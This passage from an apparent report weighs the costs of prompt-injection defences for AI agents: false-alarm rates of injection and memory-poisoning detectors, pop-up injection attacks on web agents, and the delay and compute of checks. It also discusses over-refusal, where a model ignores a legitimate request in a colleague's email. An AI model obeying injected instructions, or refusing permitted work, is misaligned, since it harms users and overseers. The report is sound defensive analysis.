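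Liu assumes that any false alarm ends the task, but the GPT-5.4 agents in the programming study usually recovered from false alarms. The difference probably comes from what the software blocked. An agent can find another way to carry out a blocked action, but it can't reword an email that somebody else sent. False alarms on incoming messages are therefore likely to reduce usefulness more than false alarms on the agent's own actions.

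### Which harmless messages suffer

False alarms are more common on some subjects than on others. The detector that did well on Shire and Kim's ordinary test blocked about a third of the harmless prompts from public collections on topics such as security and system prompts. Those prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary mail. But during an outbreak, a company's security staff would be sending this kind of message, and a filter might block their warnings about the worm. A higher threshold would not fix this, because the detector scored many of the harmless prompts as almost certain attacks. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style as those examples, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%.

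Retraining a filter on a new attack, as the rapid response approach proposes, can make it flag more harmless content. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers attacked agents with pop-ups on web pages and then trained a detector on the attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell from about 90% to zero. But when the researchers replaced the malicious text with legitimate notices, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had probably learned to flag the appearance of the pop-ups as well as their instructions. An operator who updates a filter within hours should therefore test it on recent harmless traffic before it blocks anything.

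Checks on memory can fail in the same way. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector of poisoned memories on sessions where the agents had stored only ordinary facts, such as meeting times. Across 13 models, the detector flagged about 41% of these sessions. It in effect flagged any session in which the agent recalled something before sending a message, and agents have memories largely so that they can do this.

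### What developers' claims measure

Developers often report that their defences cause few unnecessary refusals. The 2026 version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic, but these classifiers look for content about weapons, which ordinary conversations seldom resemble. Injected instructions are harder to filter because ordinary emails are full of instructions. Even if the check in the worked example wrongly flagged just 0.05% of messages, it would raise 500 false alarms per million, and only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

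Some low false-positive rates for injection detectors come from very small tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a detector with a rate of 0.5%, measured on 465 texts from a single collection. If about half of those texts were harmless, that rate amounts to one false alarm.

According to Cyber Security News (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided excessive refusals after training on GPT-Red's attacks. The claim is plausible, since that training did not reward refusing the user's task. But tests for excessive refusal usually count refusals of a user's harmless requests. A model could pass them and still ignore a legitimate request in a colleague's email, which would be the more likely side effect of training against injections.

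Safety training may also make a model's ordinary answers worse. OpenAI also trained a model on conflicts between instructions from different sources. According to a summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the model made fewer unnecessary refusals and its science and mathematics scores held steady. However, its chat answers beat those of an older model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. The loss is modest and reported here only second-hand, but a test of refusals alone would have missed it.

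A check can also make an agent more useful if it replaces human review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, and that auto mode matched or beat human review on every measure Anthropic tested. The keenest users may have adopted auto mode first, so it didn't necessarily cause the 25% difference. The comparison is also with an agent that constantly asks for approval, not with one that has no checks.

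Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that auto mode denied an action in about 10% of one customer's sessions, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That figure could come entirely from false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of a wrong denial even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

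### Delay and computing cost

Agents that take turns have to wait for each check. If a task takes 200 messages in sequence, a 0.2-second check on every message adds 40 seconds, and a five-second check adds almost 17 minutes. If the slow check runs only on messages the fast one flags, and the fast one flags 8.5% of them, the slow check runs on 17 messages and the total delay is about two minutes. The software can hide much of this delay by letting the agent start reading while the check runs and holding back its tool calls and outgoing messages until the result arrives. If the check finds a payload, the software has to discard whatever the agent has written since reading it.

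The computing a filter needs depends on how much each check reads. Over a task with 200 messages, a filter that checks only the new message each time reads 200 messages. One that rereads the whole conversation each time, to catch a payload split into harmless-looking parts, reads 20,100, about 100 times as many. An operator can save some computing by checking each message once when an agent sends it, instead of once for each recipient. A message to 20 agents then needs one check instead of 20.

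A larger checking model isn't always better. Liu asked two general models with 7 and 8 billion parameters whether a tool result was trying to make the assistant do something its user hadn't requested. The models caught 57% and 55% of the attacks in one AgentDojo test at a 1% false-positive rate, while the Horizon-Labs detector, with 308 million parameters, caught 82%. Training on the kind of text that agents read mattered more than size in this test, which didn't include attacks adapted to the detectors.

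Like Anthropic's probes, *PIShield* (2025) saves computation by using a language model's internal activations. It raised few false alarms on long documents, where several other detectors raised very many.
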